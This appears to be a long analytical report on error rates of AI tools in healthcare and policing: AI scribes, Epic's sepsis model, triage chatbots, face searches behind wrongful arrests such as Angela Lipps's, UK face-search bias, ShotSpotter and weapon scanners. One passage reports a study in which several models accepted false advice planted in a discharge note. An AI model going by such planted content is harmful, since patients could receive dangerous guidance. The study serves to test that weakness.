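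The checker is also an AI tool, and the researchers validated it on only five summaries, where it agreed with physicians on 97% of the statements. The true rate could therefore be a few points higher or lower. When the summary tool summarized the same record twice, the two summaries had the same meaning only 38% of the time. On average, it used 5.8% of a patient's notes, which might be enough if the record is repetitive and the tool selects the right notes.

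Of the clinicians surveyed, 46% were comfortable relying on the summaries with little checking. That is a lot of trust to place in a tool with seven flagged statements per summary, though Yesil Science presents the figure as a sign of scepticism.

An earlier test of an Epic summary tool seems much more favourable. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians at UC San Diego on 147 summaries. The physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations only five times, though one hallucination described a patient's "severe" heart valve disease as "moderate". Bodanki and colleagues found about two hundred times as many hallucinations per summary. The tests used different versions of the software, but much of the gap is probably because the San Diego physicians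 wrote down what they happened to notice, whereas the automated checker went through every statement.

### Why error rates run from 1% to over 30%

Much of the variation comes from what the researchers count and what they divide it by.

| Published rate | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Sentences in the draft that contain something invented | Asgari and colleagues |
| 3.5% | Sentences in the conversation that the draft should have covered but did not | Asgari and colleagues |
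| 11.5% | Drafts with at least one hallucination | Taylor |
| 26% | Key facts that are missing or wrong | Anderson and colleagues |
| 32% | Drafts with an error of any type | Taylor |

Asgari and colleagues had doctors check 12,999 sentences in 450 machine-written notes, and 191, or about 1.5%, contained hallucinations. Because a note averages about 29 sentences, up to four notes in ten could have contained one. The doctors judged that 84 of the 191 could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

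Their omission rate also looks low because the denominator includes every sentence spoken in the consultation, even small talk that nobody would write down. Per note, the tool left out almost four sentences that it should have covered. Anderson and colleagues counted only facts that belonged in the note, which makes their rate much higher.

Error rates also change with the software's settings. When Asgari and colleagues added a step in which the model extracted facts from the conversation before writing the note, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 in a set of 25 consultations. A vendor could make a change like this in an ordinary update.

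Newer models can reduce the errors. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, Verma, Bains and colleagues tested two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude on simulated ward rounds. Accuracy rose from 69% with the older version to 80% with the newer one. Both versions were old when the paper appeared in July 2026, so current scribes may do better than any of the figures in the table.

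All of these rates describe drafts, not the signed notes that go into patients' records. In spring 2026 Taylor Anderson, the lead author of the five-scribe test, told Federal Practitioner that no research had examined notes after editing, according to the article on The Hospitalist's site. Among the UC Davis drafts for which the vendor supplied data, doctors left about 15% unedited. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most drafts had no errors to correct. There is still some reason for concern, because reviewers in a trial at NYU Langone Health found more errors in AI-drafted discharge papers than in those written by doctors, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

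### Epic's sepsis warning

Epic also supplies hundreds of American hospitals with a tool that predicts sepsis. Early warning matters because each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in deaths, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan's hospitals published an outside test of the first version of Epic's sepsis prediction model, using 38,455 hospital stays. They measured how often the tool gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Guessing would achieve 50%. The researchers found 63%, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's own fact sheet, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review).

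The dispute was partly about what counts as sepsis. Epic had defined it by billing codes, which one of the researchers called imprecise in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The researchers also left out scores the tool produced after a clinician had intervened.

The tool had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, meaning that it raised no alert for 83% of the patients without sepsis. The base rate was 6.6%, which the paper rounds to 7%. For every 1,000 hospital stays, this works out as follows:

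| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Only 22 of the 181 alerts were right, a positive predictive value of about 12%. Clinicians learned nothing new from many of those 22. Across the whole study, the tool raised alerts for 6,971 hospital stays, and 183 of them involved a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Clinicians would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find one such patient.

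Later research suggested that the tool was partly picking up on what doctors already suspected. When a doctor orders a sepsis test or starts treatment, the tool can use the order in the patient's record. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 patients in which the tool looked accurate if the researchers included predictions made after such tests or treatments, when a warning was too late to be of much use.

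Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. Each hospital trains it on its own patients' data, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Some hospitals kept using version 1 for a while. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers two emergency departments in Houston that used version 1 throughout 2023, where it detected only about 15% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window.

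The second version of the model is better at distinguishing patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covers 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, reports scores of 82% to 92% on the same measure that the Michigan team had found to be 63%. But performance varied widely between hospitals, and staff still received many false alerts.

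*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found a positive predictive value of 14.5% for version 2, compared with 12% for the old version at Michigan. However, only 3.3% of the hospital stays in the 2026 study involved sepsis, half the Michigan rate. If version 2 performed equally well at Michigan's base rate, about 26% of its alerts would be right. This comparison is rough because the studies defined sepsis differently.

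Tuttle and colleagues also show how the choice of denominator can make a warning tool look better. The software recalculates each patient's risk repeatedly during a stay, but most studies use only the highest score before sepsis begins. When the researchers counted every prediction separately, the positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%. A hospital should ask for both figures. It should also ask for the number of alerts per nurse per shift, because that affects how long staff will keep paying attention.

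### Chatbots that advise patients

People increasingly ask chatbots whether they need a doctor and how soon. A chatbot that advises someone to wait when they need emergency care can do harm without any clinician seeing the mistake.

Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested OpenAI's consumer health product in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 variations. In 52% of the emergencies, the chatbot recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. The cases were chosen to be difficult, so the figure is not the failure rate among ordinary users. OpenAI has also released newer models since.

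Testing a medical chatbot without patients can make it look much safer than it is. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain and asked them what was wrong and where they should seek help. The chatbots named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the full scenario. People using the same chatbots named one in less than 35% of cases, and they chose the right level of care no more often than people who used a search engine or their own knowledge. The chatbot users often left out important details or did not follow the advice.

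Chatbots can also repeat errors already in a medical document. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study in which researchers added to a discharge note the false advice that patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet should drink cold milk. Several models accepted it. A scribe's mistake in a note could spread the same way to any tool that later reads the record.

### Device recalls and harm to patients

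AI that reads scans or guides surgery usually counts as a medical device, so regulators keep some record of its failures. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A recall shows that a product had a fault, but the fault may not have injured anyone, and the remedy may be a software update.

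The FDA also collects reports of malfunctions and injuries. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the agency had received at least 100 such reports about a navigation system for sinus surgery since its maker added AI, compared with eight before. The reports are unconfirmed and do not establish that the AI caused the problems. Surgeons may also have used the system in more operations. But the count could be too low, because hospitals do not report every malfunction and a surgeon may not know that the software was at fault.

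There is even less record of what happens to patients after errors in AI scribes' notes and record summaries. The severity ratings from UC Davis and the harm scores from the five-scribe test are clinicians' opinions about what an error could do if nobody corrected it, and neither study followed patients to see what happened. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for this kind of research, cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries, only one of which analysed the risks to patient safety. According to epocrates, Stanford researchers concluded after a ten-week pilot of AI-drafted hospital summaries that the safety risk was minimal, but the evidence came from physicians' own reports on a single ward.

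The Auditor General of Ontario reported a privacy incident from September 2024, in which an unapproved transcription tool belonging to a former hospital employee recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff.

The lack of documented injuries is weak evidence that AI scribes are safe. Once a doctor signs a note, an error in it looks like the doctor's own. If a patient later receives the wrong drug, an investigator may have no reason to suspect the scribe. A hospital can trace such an error only if it has kept the scribe's draft, and ideally the recording, along with the signed note.

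## Face searches that led police to the wrong person

Errors in face searches have left a clearer record than errors in clinical notes, which may never be traced to the software. An innocent person in jail has a lawyer with every reason to ask how the police got the name. These searches take a still image, such as a frame from a bank's security camera, and look for the same face in a database of known people. Unlike someone stopped after a false alert from a live camera, a person wrongly picked out by a still-image search may live a thousand miles away and learn of the match only when police arrive with a warrant.

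### How a search works

As with live cameras, the software turns the face into a list of numbers, called a template, and scores its similarity to stored templates. Here, the stored templates come from every photo in the database (the gallery). The software then lists the most similar faces in order.

Two settings, a maximum number of faces and the threshold, control the length of the list, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). Without a threshold, the software returns the nearest faces every time, even if the person in the photo is not in the gallery. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from the US standards agency that tests these products, describes searching without a threshold as appropriate for police investigations, because people review the results. It also warns that similarity scores are not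 probabilities. A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the two photos show the same person.

Large galleries nearly always contain a lookalike. If p is the chance that photos of two different people score above the threshold, and N is the number of photos in the gallery, then for someone who is not in it:

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose the software has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly matching a face to a photo of someone else. In a gallery of 10,000 photos, a search has about a 1% chance of producing at least one false match. In a gallery of a million, the chance is 63%. In one of 19 million, the size of Britain's police collection, it is practically 100%, with an average of 19 false matches per search. The risk varies between real faces, since relatives and people of the same age, sex and ethnicity look more alike, but a bigger gallery still makes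 a false match more likely. Better software lowers the risk for each photo, but a bigger gallery can cancel the gain.

A lookalike can then spoil a photo line-up, in which a witness sees the suspect's picture among pictures of people who had nothing to do with the crime. If police found an innocent suspect through a mistaken tip, for example, that person has no special reason to resemble the culprit. In a fair line-up of six, a witness who guesses will pick the suspect one time in six. But face search software picks a suspect out of thousands or millions of faces for resemblance to the culprit. The other five people in the line-up look less like the culprit, so a witness who honestly chooses the closest face will choose the suspect. Police then seem to have two independent pieces of evidence, although both are based on the same resemblance.

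Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) link at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. The ACLU is a campaign group that has represented several of the people arrested. An officer who compares the two photos by eye faces the same problem.

### The American arrests

By June 2026, the public record included at least 15 wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a wrong face search result. Yu and Wessler name 14 people arrested between February 2019 and August 2025. Most of the known cases involve Black people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) gives a lower count of at least nine as of March 2026.

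Any such count is a minimum. Kimberlee Williams, the fourteenth person on the ACLU's list, spent six months in jail in 2021, but her case became public only in 2026. Defendants may never learn that a face search produced their name, particularly if police leave the search out of the warrant application. People released after a few hours may not sue, and the count excludes people whom police only question. As with the database of invented citations, the list cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

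### Angela Lipps

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating bank frauds in which a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars in April and May 2025. Fargo's police had no face search software of their own. The neighbouring West Fargo force ran a search with Clearview AI, whose gallery holds more than 60 billion images taken from websites and social media. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, said the software "identified a potential suspect with similar features to Angela Lipps", in a statement quoted in PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*.

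Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, had never been to North Dakota. West Fargo's police did not have enough evidence to charge anyone, according to IBTimes UK's *Tennessee Grandmother Angela Lipps Jailed After AI Facial Recognition Error*. But a Fargo detective compared the suspect with Lipps's driving licence and social media photos, and concluded from the face, body type and hair that she was the culprit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Facial recognition is jailing the wrong people*. FindLaw notes that county prosecutors applied for a warrant and a judge approved it. Nobody from the Fargo police contacted Lipps before US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July, while she was babysitting four children.

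She spent 163 days in custody, or five months and ten days. She was in a Tennessee jail for 108 days, until the end of October, and in North Dakota for another 55 before her release on 24 December. News reports give the total as five months, nearly six months or six months.

The reasons for the long stay in Tennessee are less clear. FindLaw attributes it to her attempt to contest extradition, while IBTimes UK reports that a sheriff's office failed to pass on her agreement to be extradited. Fargo police said they could not tell whether she had been fighting extradition or serving time for a probation violation. The face search led to her arrest, but other failures, or possibly an unrelated matter, may account for some of the 108 days.

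Bank records cleared Lipps by showing that she was buying cigarettes and depositing Social Security cheques in Tennessee when police said she was in Fargo. Her lawyer requested the records immediately, but Fargo police did not meet him and Lipps until 19 December. According to The Jerusalem Post, prosecutors then dismissed the charges without prejudice, which means they could file them again. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that by then she had lost her home, her car and her dog because she could not pay her bills from jail.

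In March 2026, Fargo police first said they had used the right safeguards. A week later Zibolski, the police chief, apologised. MPR News (2026) reported that he had only just discovered, eight months after the arrest, that the lead came from the neighbouring force's AI software, not a state database.

Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. Her complaint, as TechSpot describes it, alleges that the search used the photo on the fake identity card rather than the bank's camera footage, and that the detective failed to disclose this. If true, this affects where the fault lies, because the photo on a fake card may not show the person carrying it. Even a correct match to that photo would not establish who was at the counter.

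### Kimberlee Williams and Robert Dillon

It is not clear who ran the search in the Williams case. Somebody had impersonated account holders at bank branches in three Maryland counties in December 2019 and January 2020. According to Yu and Wessler, a bank investigator sent the suspect's picture to Crimedex, an e-mail list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and sent back Williams's name and photo. The bank investigator told Montgomery County police that the identification came from facial recognition software, but told the other two counties only that somebody had "recognized" her as a suspect in the Montgomery case, which made the software's guess look like a human identification backed by another police force.

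Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. The detectives compared the photos themselves, thought the two women looked alike, and did not check where she had been, although her social media posts from the time showed locations in Oklahoma. One of the frauds involved a cheque made out to a name that matched none of the account holders, and nobody investigated that name either. Guards at a military base found the warrants during a routine identity check in June 2021, when Williams was helping her daughter with a food delivery.

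Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, suspected Robert Dillon of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away, but they relied on a face match, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). Dillon was later cleared and joined an ACLU lawsuit in June 2026. The ACLU's list dates the arrest to August 2024, while CBS News gives the year as 2023 and his first name as Richard.

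### What the British test measured

British police can search the Police National Database's roughly 19 million photographs of people in custody. They run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) published by the Home Office, the interior ministry. In December 2025 the government released the National Physical Laboratory's test of the software used for these searches, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID version 5.5.

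The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers (actors, film extras and police cadets). It searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 real custody photos, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches, the gallery included a photo of the volunteer, and with no threshold the software ranked the right person first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches, the volunteer was not in the gallery, so any face scoring above the threshold was a false positive.

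The false positive rate is the share of those 3,914 searches that returned at least one face above the threshold. Each group's rate is calculated only from searches for people in that group.

| Threshold | Right person found, when in the gallery | False positives, white | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
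| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, about one search in ten for a Black woman who was not in the gallery returned somebody else's custody photo. The person in that photo is the one at risk, and usually belongs to the same demographic group as the woman in the search photo. The one-in-ten rate is not the share of Black women whom police would wrongly suspect, or the share of matches that are wrong.

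The gap between the Black and white false positive rates is real at all three settings, but its size depends on the setting. The Black rate is about four times the white rate at 0.70, ten times at 0.75 and about 140 times at 0.80. The ratio at 0.80 is unreliable because the laboratory's standard error for the white rate, a measure of its uncertainty, is as large as the rate itself. This suggests that all the false positives among white volunteers at that setting came from one person.

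Who is wrongly matched also depends on which groups the police search for. With equal numbers of search photos from each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the wrong people at the top of the list and white men 4%. When the laboratory adjusted the mix of search photos to match police arrests, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%. The laboratory concluded that the choice of search photos can have a larger effect than the algorithm's bias. However, Black women accounted for only about 1% of the arrests used in the adjustment, so they were still heavily overrepresented among the false matches.

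### The dispute over the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the government published the test, according to internal documents described in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the following month, after forces complained about getting too few leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, about 10,500 fewer would return a possible match.

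The forces' concern was reasonable, since a missed match can leave a crime unsolved. But the drop from 56% to 14% does not show how many of the lost leads were useful. On the laboratory's photos, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would lose less than 2% of the correct matches and remove more than 90% of the false ones. Police photos are often much worse than the laboratory's, which lowers the scores of correct matches, so the forces probably lost a larger share of them.

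Scottish figures suggest that many of the lost leads were wrong. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* describes a review that attributed the 2% match rate to poor custody photos. If the rate elsewhere in Britain was at all similar, most searches that returned a possible match returned only the wrong people. The chiefs could have checked this before they reversed the order by rerunning a few hundred old searches, with known outcomes, at both thresholds.

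The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. The Home Office claims that, at that threshold, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the differences between groups are large.

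The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data in Britain, learned of the bias only days before publication. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned after a false match. The APCC (2025), the association of elected commissioners who oversee the police, said the lack of any known harm was "more by luck than design".

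The Home Office has bought an algorithm from Idemia to replace Cognitec's. It planned to test it in operation early in 2026, and Cognitec's was to stay in use while the new system was being developed. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that on the same photos, over a wide range of thresholds, Idemia's software found every volunteer who was in the gallery and returned nobody for those who were not. Cognitec's avoided false positives only at a threshold where it missed 8% of the people it should have found.

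A system with a perfect score on this test could still misidentify people in police searches. By the rule of thumb for tests with no observed errors, the actual false positive rate could still be nearly 0.1%, or higher because the photos came from only 401 people. Police also search a gallery about a hundred times larger than the laboratory's, using worse photos.

### How the best algorithms compare

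The US government's tests also show large differences between products. In 2019, NIST found higher false positive rates for African American women in searches of 1.6 million police photos, but the fairest algorithms were also among the most accurate (Price, 2019, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*).

NIST's more recent test, with results updated in December 2025, uses a gallery of about 728,000 border-crossing photos and compares men and women from four regions of birth. Its examples include false positive rates about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women, and 19 times higher for West African women. In the best example, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. The 200-fold gap is partly due to the gallery having over three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gave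 them more chances of a false match. The gallery had fewer than half as many West African women as Eastern European women, so the 19-fold gap probably understates the difference.

Even the best algorithms have not eliminated these gaps. Singal (2026) reported in August that vendors' accuracy in database searches was converging (*NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*). The following month, Singal reported that group differences persisted in NIST's separate test, which compares one photo with another (*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*). A police force can avoid the largest differences by choosing a good product and keeping it up to date. Britain's police were using a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which the company had since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report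 reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

### Software, photographs and police work

Patrick Grother, who has long run NIST's face recognition tests, said in his June 2026 talk *Face Recognition* that a search will always succeed if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the gallery, the gallery photo is not too old, and the image is unmanipulated and of good enough quality. He made exceptions for twins and group differences, among other things.

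Police can choose the algorithm and reject a bad photo, but they usually can't know beforehand whether the culprit is in the gallery. If the culprit isn't there, even an excellent algorithm with no threshold will return the closest lookalikes. A larger gallery makes those lookalikes more convincing, so better software does not remove the need for other evidence.

Poor photos cause false matches as well as missed ones. Grother's slides show a 32-by-24-pixel picture getting a high similarity score against the wrong person. A minimum image quality requirement would prevent some of these errors, and anyone who ran a search with a poorer image would be at fault. If Lipps's complaint is right, the main problem in her case was the choice of photo.

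In most of the American cases with published details, police could have ruled out the suspect without any technical knowledge. Yu and Wessler report that Michael Oliver had tattoos covering his arms, that Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and that Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the man police were looking for. In Nijeer Parks's case, police did not wait for fingerprint and DNA results that would have pointed to someone else. Wessler told A&E that police also had fingerprints and DNA in the Lipps case. He argues that officers should check a face match as carefully as they would an anonymous tip.

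Most of the fault for the arrests lies with the police, because they treated wrong leads from software and photographs as identifications. Biased software still matters because it exposes more innocent people from some groups to careless police work. British rules require a trained operator and then an investigating officer to review each result and look for other evidence. That may be why Britain has no reported wrongful arrests from these searches, though forces may also have failed to recognise or report them. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that audits of five forces found lower compliance with data protection rules for still-image searches than for live cameras.

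A police force can arrest the wrong person because of a face search even if it owns no face search software. Fargo's lead came from a neighbouring force, and Maryland's came from a stranger on an e-mail list. Rules meant to prevent such arrests therefore need to cover every lead from a face search, whoever ran it, and require officers to record the search photo, the software and the other faces it returned.

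## Gunshot alerts, weapon scanners, crime forecasts and machine-written police reports

A wrong face match points to a particular person, who may eventually be able to prove the police made a mistake. Other police tools produce a location, an alarm or a paragraph of text, and it can be much harder to determine whether that output was wrong.

### Gunshot detection

ShotSpotter, made by the American company SoundThinking, listens for gunfire through microphones spread across a neighbourhood. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), an algorithm picks out sounds that resemble gunshots and locates their source by comparing when, and from what angle, they reached different sensors. A SoundThinking employee then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. Fireworks are a known cause of false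 alerts.

Several cities have counted how often officers find evidence of a shooting after a gunshot alert. Chicago police responded to 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021 and found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases. The New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* found that between 8% and 20% of alerts in the months it sampled were confirmed as shootings. For Detroit, Route Fifty's *As Detroit weighs renewal, ShotSpotter data raises cost-benefit questions* (2026) reports figures from SoundThinking itself. Signal Cleveland's *Cleveland to replace ShotSpotter with Flock Safety* describes a city-funded evaluation by Cleveland State University.

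| City and period | Result counted | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2020–21 | Evidence of a gun crime | 9% |
| New York, June 2023 | Confirmed shooting | 13% |
| Detroit, 2024–25 | Shell casings recovered | 12% |
| Cleveland, 2023–24 | Any report by the responding officer | 10% |

Of the 940 ShotSpotter alerts in New York City in June 2023, officers confirmed 122 as shootings and judged 47 to be unfounded, for example because they found firecrackers. They could not tell what had caused the other 771. These figures come from auditors working for Brad Lander, then the city's comptroller, and they do not support his claim that the system sends officers to "car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87 percent of the time" (New York City Comptroller, *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, 2025).

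In its reply to the audit, SoundThinking points out that a real gunshot often leaves nothing to find. The shooter may have left before the police arrive, a revolver does not eject its casings, and a bullet fired into the air may hit nothing nearby. A lack of evidence therefore doesn't show whether an alert was right or wrong. On the New York figures, the share of alerts that were real gunshots (the positive predictive value) could be anywhere between 13% and 95%. The police department told the auditors that later investigation may confirm more shootings, but the department does not record those cases.

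ShotSpotter alerts can be compared with 911 calls, since people also mistake fireworks for gunfire. In Pittsburgh, officers classed 25% of ShotSpotter alerts and 24% of 911 calls about gunfire as unfounded, according to the City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025). The same audit counts 63% of alerts as "productive", but that includes the 45% of all alerts for which officers decided no report was needed. *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City* reports a somewhat larger difference in Kansas City, where alerts were 15% more likely than 911 calls to be classed as unfounded.

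Gunshot alerts look much less reliable without a matching 911 call. *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation*, by Cook and Soliman, covers a 12-month pilot in North Carolina with 1,447 gunfire notifications, of which police confirmed 282. Its percentages imply that police confirmed about 9% of the notifications that came from ShotSpotter alone and 34% of the rest. False alerts may explain some of that gap, as may real shots that hit nobody and that no one thought worth reporting. The Wilson Center at Duke University's law school, which published a similar evaluation of Fayetteville, suggests giving lower priority to single-shot alerts without a 911 call.

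New York's contract did little to discourage false alerts. It required the system to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire and measured this as follows:

performance = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed or wrongly dismissed)

A false alert raises this score. In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts and missed or dismissed 30 shootings, so it scored 78%. Another 165 false alerts for fireworks would have raised its score to the 90% target.

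Over all of 2022, Manhattan's score was about 88%, with 1,518 alerts and 213 missed or dismissed shootings. If police confirmed 8% to 20% of those alerts, as they did across the city, the system found only 36% to 59% of the shootings that police could confirm. This rough estimate is closer to the system's sensitivity than the contract's figure is, but it leaves out any shooting that both the sensors and the public missed.

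SoundThinking (2024) objected that the audit "measures the wrong thing" and ignored whether police learn of gunfire quickly and save lives. Some evidence supports these benefits. The New York auditors found that officers reached ShotSpotter alerts 98 seconds faster than 911 reports of outdoor gunfire. The Cleveland researchers concluded that without the system, police would probably not know about 90% of the shots fired in the city, and found that it reliably identified when and where someone had fired a gun, according to GovTech's *Report Finds ShotSpotter Results Mixed for Cleveland Police*.

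The evidence on lives saved is less certain. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* cites a University of Chicago estimate that the system saves 85 lives a year in Chicago. The researchers gave that estimate roughly a three-in-four chance of being right. Cleveland's police credited the system with saving 53 people. In all but one of those cases, somebody also called 911, on average four minutes after the alert. The researchers reviewing the Cleveland cases had no medical records to check whether the earlier alert affected survival. The Chicago and Kansas City research found no reduction in the number of gunshot victims.

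Unnecessary alerts can also harm other people. Cleveland's system sent 21 alerts a day, all with top priority, and the researchers concluded that this probably slowed the response to other calls, including some about domestic violence. In the period that Chicago's inspector general examined, 1,056 alerts led police to stop a total of 1,740 people, and police recovered a gun after 152 of those alerts. Some officers also mentioned how frequent alerts were in an area when they wrote up stops, so a false alert could add to suspicion of somebody who was nowhere near it.

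An alert can also make officers expect an armed person. In January 2024, three Chicago officers were responding to a gunshot alert when they saw a boy standing near a house. One officer heard a bang and fired in the boy's direction, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago police officer fired gun toward boy after hearing fireworks, COPA says* (2024). COPA, the city's police oversight agency, confirmed that nobody had used a gun against the officers. The bang came from fireworks, though the earlier alert may have been correct.

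Cities have drawn different conclusions about ShotSpotter from similar figures. Chicago switched it off in September 2024, while Detroit's council voted five to four in June 2026 to renew its contract, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026). CBS News reports that Chicago does not own the data that SoundThinking collected there, so a city that wants to judge the system later should make sure its contract gives it the records.

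### Weapon detection

Weapon scanner alerts are much easier to check, because an officer can search the bag. Scanners made by the American company Evolv have two pillars that people walk between without emptying their pockets. Sensors measure how objects disturb an electromagnetic field, and software checks whether the pattern looks like a weapon.

New York's police tried Evolv's weapon scanners at 20 subway stations for a month in summer 2024. In October, the Associated Press reported that 2,749 scans had produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns. About 4% of scans led to a false alarm, which would mean about 43,000 false alarms per million passengers scanned. Only 9% of the alarms were for a knife, and the police did not say how many of the knives were illegal to carry. Evolv's chief executive had told investors before the pilot that subways were not a good use for the product.

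The pilot could not measure how many weapons the scanners missed, because officers did not search people who passed without an alarm. Such misses may be discovered only after someone uses the weapon. In a November 2024 complaint against Evolv, the US Federal Trade Commission described a school where the scanner failed to detect a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. Evolv settled and said the case concerned past marketing language, not the system's ability to improve security.

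Other products scan ordinary security camera footage for guns. On 20 October 2025, one made by Omnilert raised an alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Taki Allen, a student, was sitting outside with friends after football practice and had put an empty crisp packet in his pocket. Police arrived with guns drawn, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him. They found no weapon and showed him the picture that had set off the alert.

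The district's security staff had already reviewed and cancelled the alert. The principal did not realise this and reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support. Omnilert acknowledged that there had been no gun but said the process had "functioned as intended", because its software is meant to send possible threats to people for quick verification. That defence covers only the company's part of the process. The verification worked, but the cancellation did not reach the principal, so a school testing such a system should also test whether cancellations reach the people who act on alerts.

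### Crime forecasts

Place-based forecasting software uses past crime reports to predict where and when particular crimes are likely, so that police can send patrols there. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, ran the best-known independent test in 2023, though it is now mainly of historical interest. The Markup compared 23,631 predictions from Geolitica, formerly called PredPol, with the crimes reported in Plainfield, New Jersey. The predictions covered most of 2018, and each specified a type of crime, a small area and a police shift. Fewer than 100, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime.

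That is a very poor record for a tool that directs officers to specific places. But burglary is rare in any one small area during a single shift, so even a good forecast would usually be wrong. Judging whether the software was worse than the alternatives requires comparing it with a simple map of last year's crimes, or with the places that experienced officers would have chosen.

Vendors of such tools can also argue that patrols prevented the predicted crimes, but this is unlikely to explain much in Plainfield, where a police captain told The Markup that officers rarely, if ever, used the predictions. However, the count includes only reported crime, so a correct prediction of an unreported burglary would look wrong.

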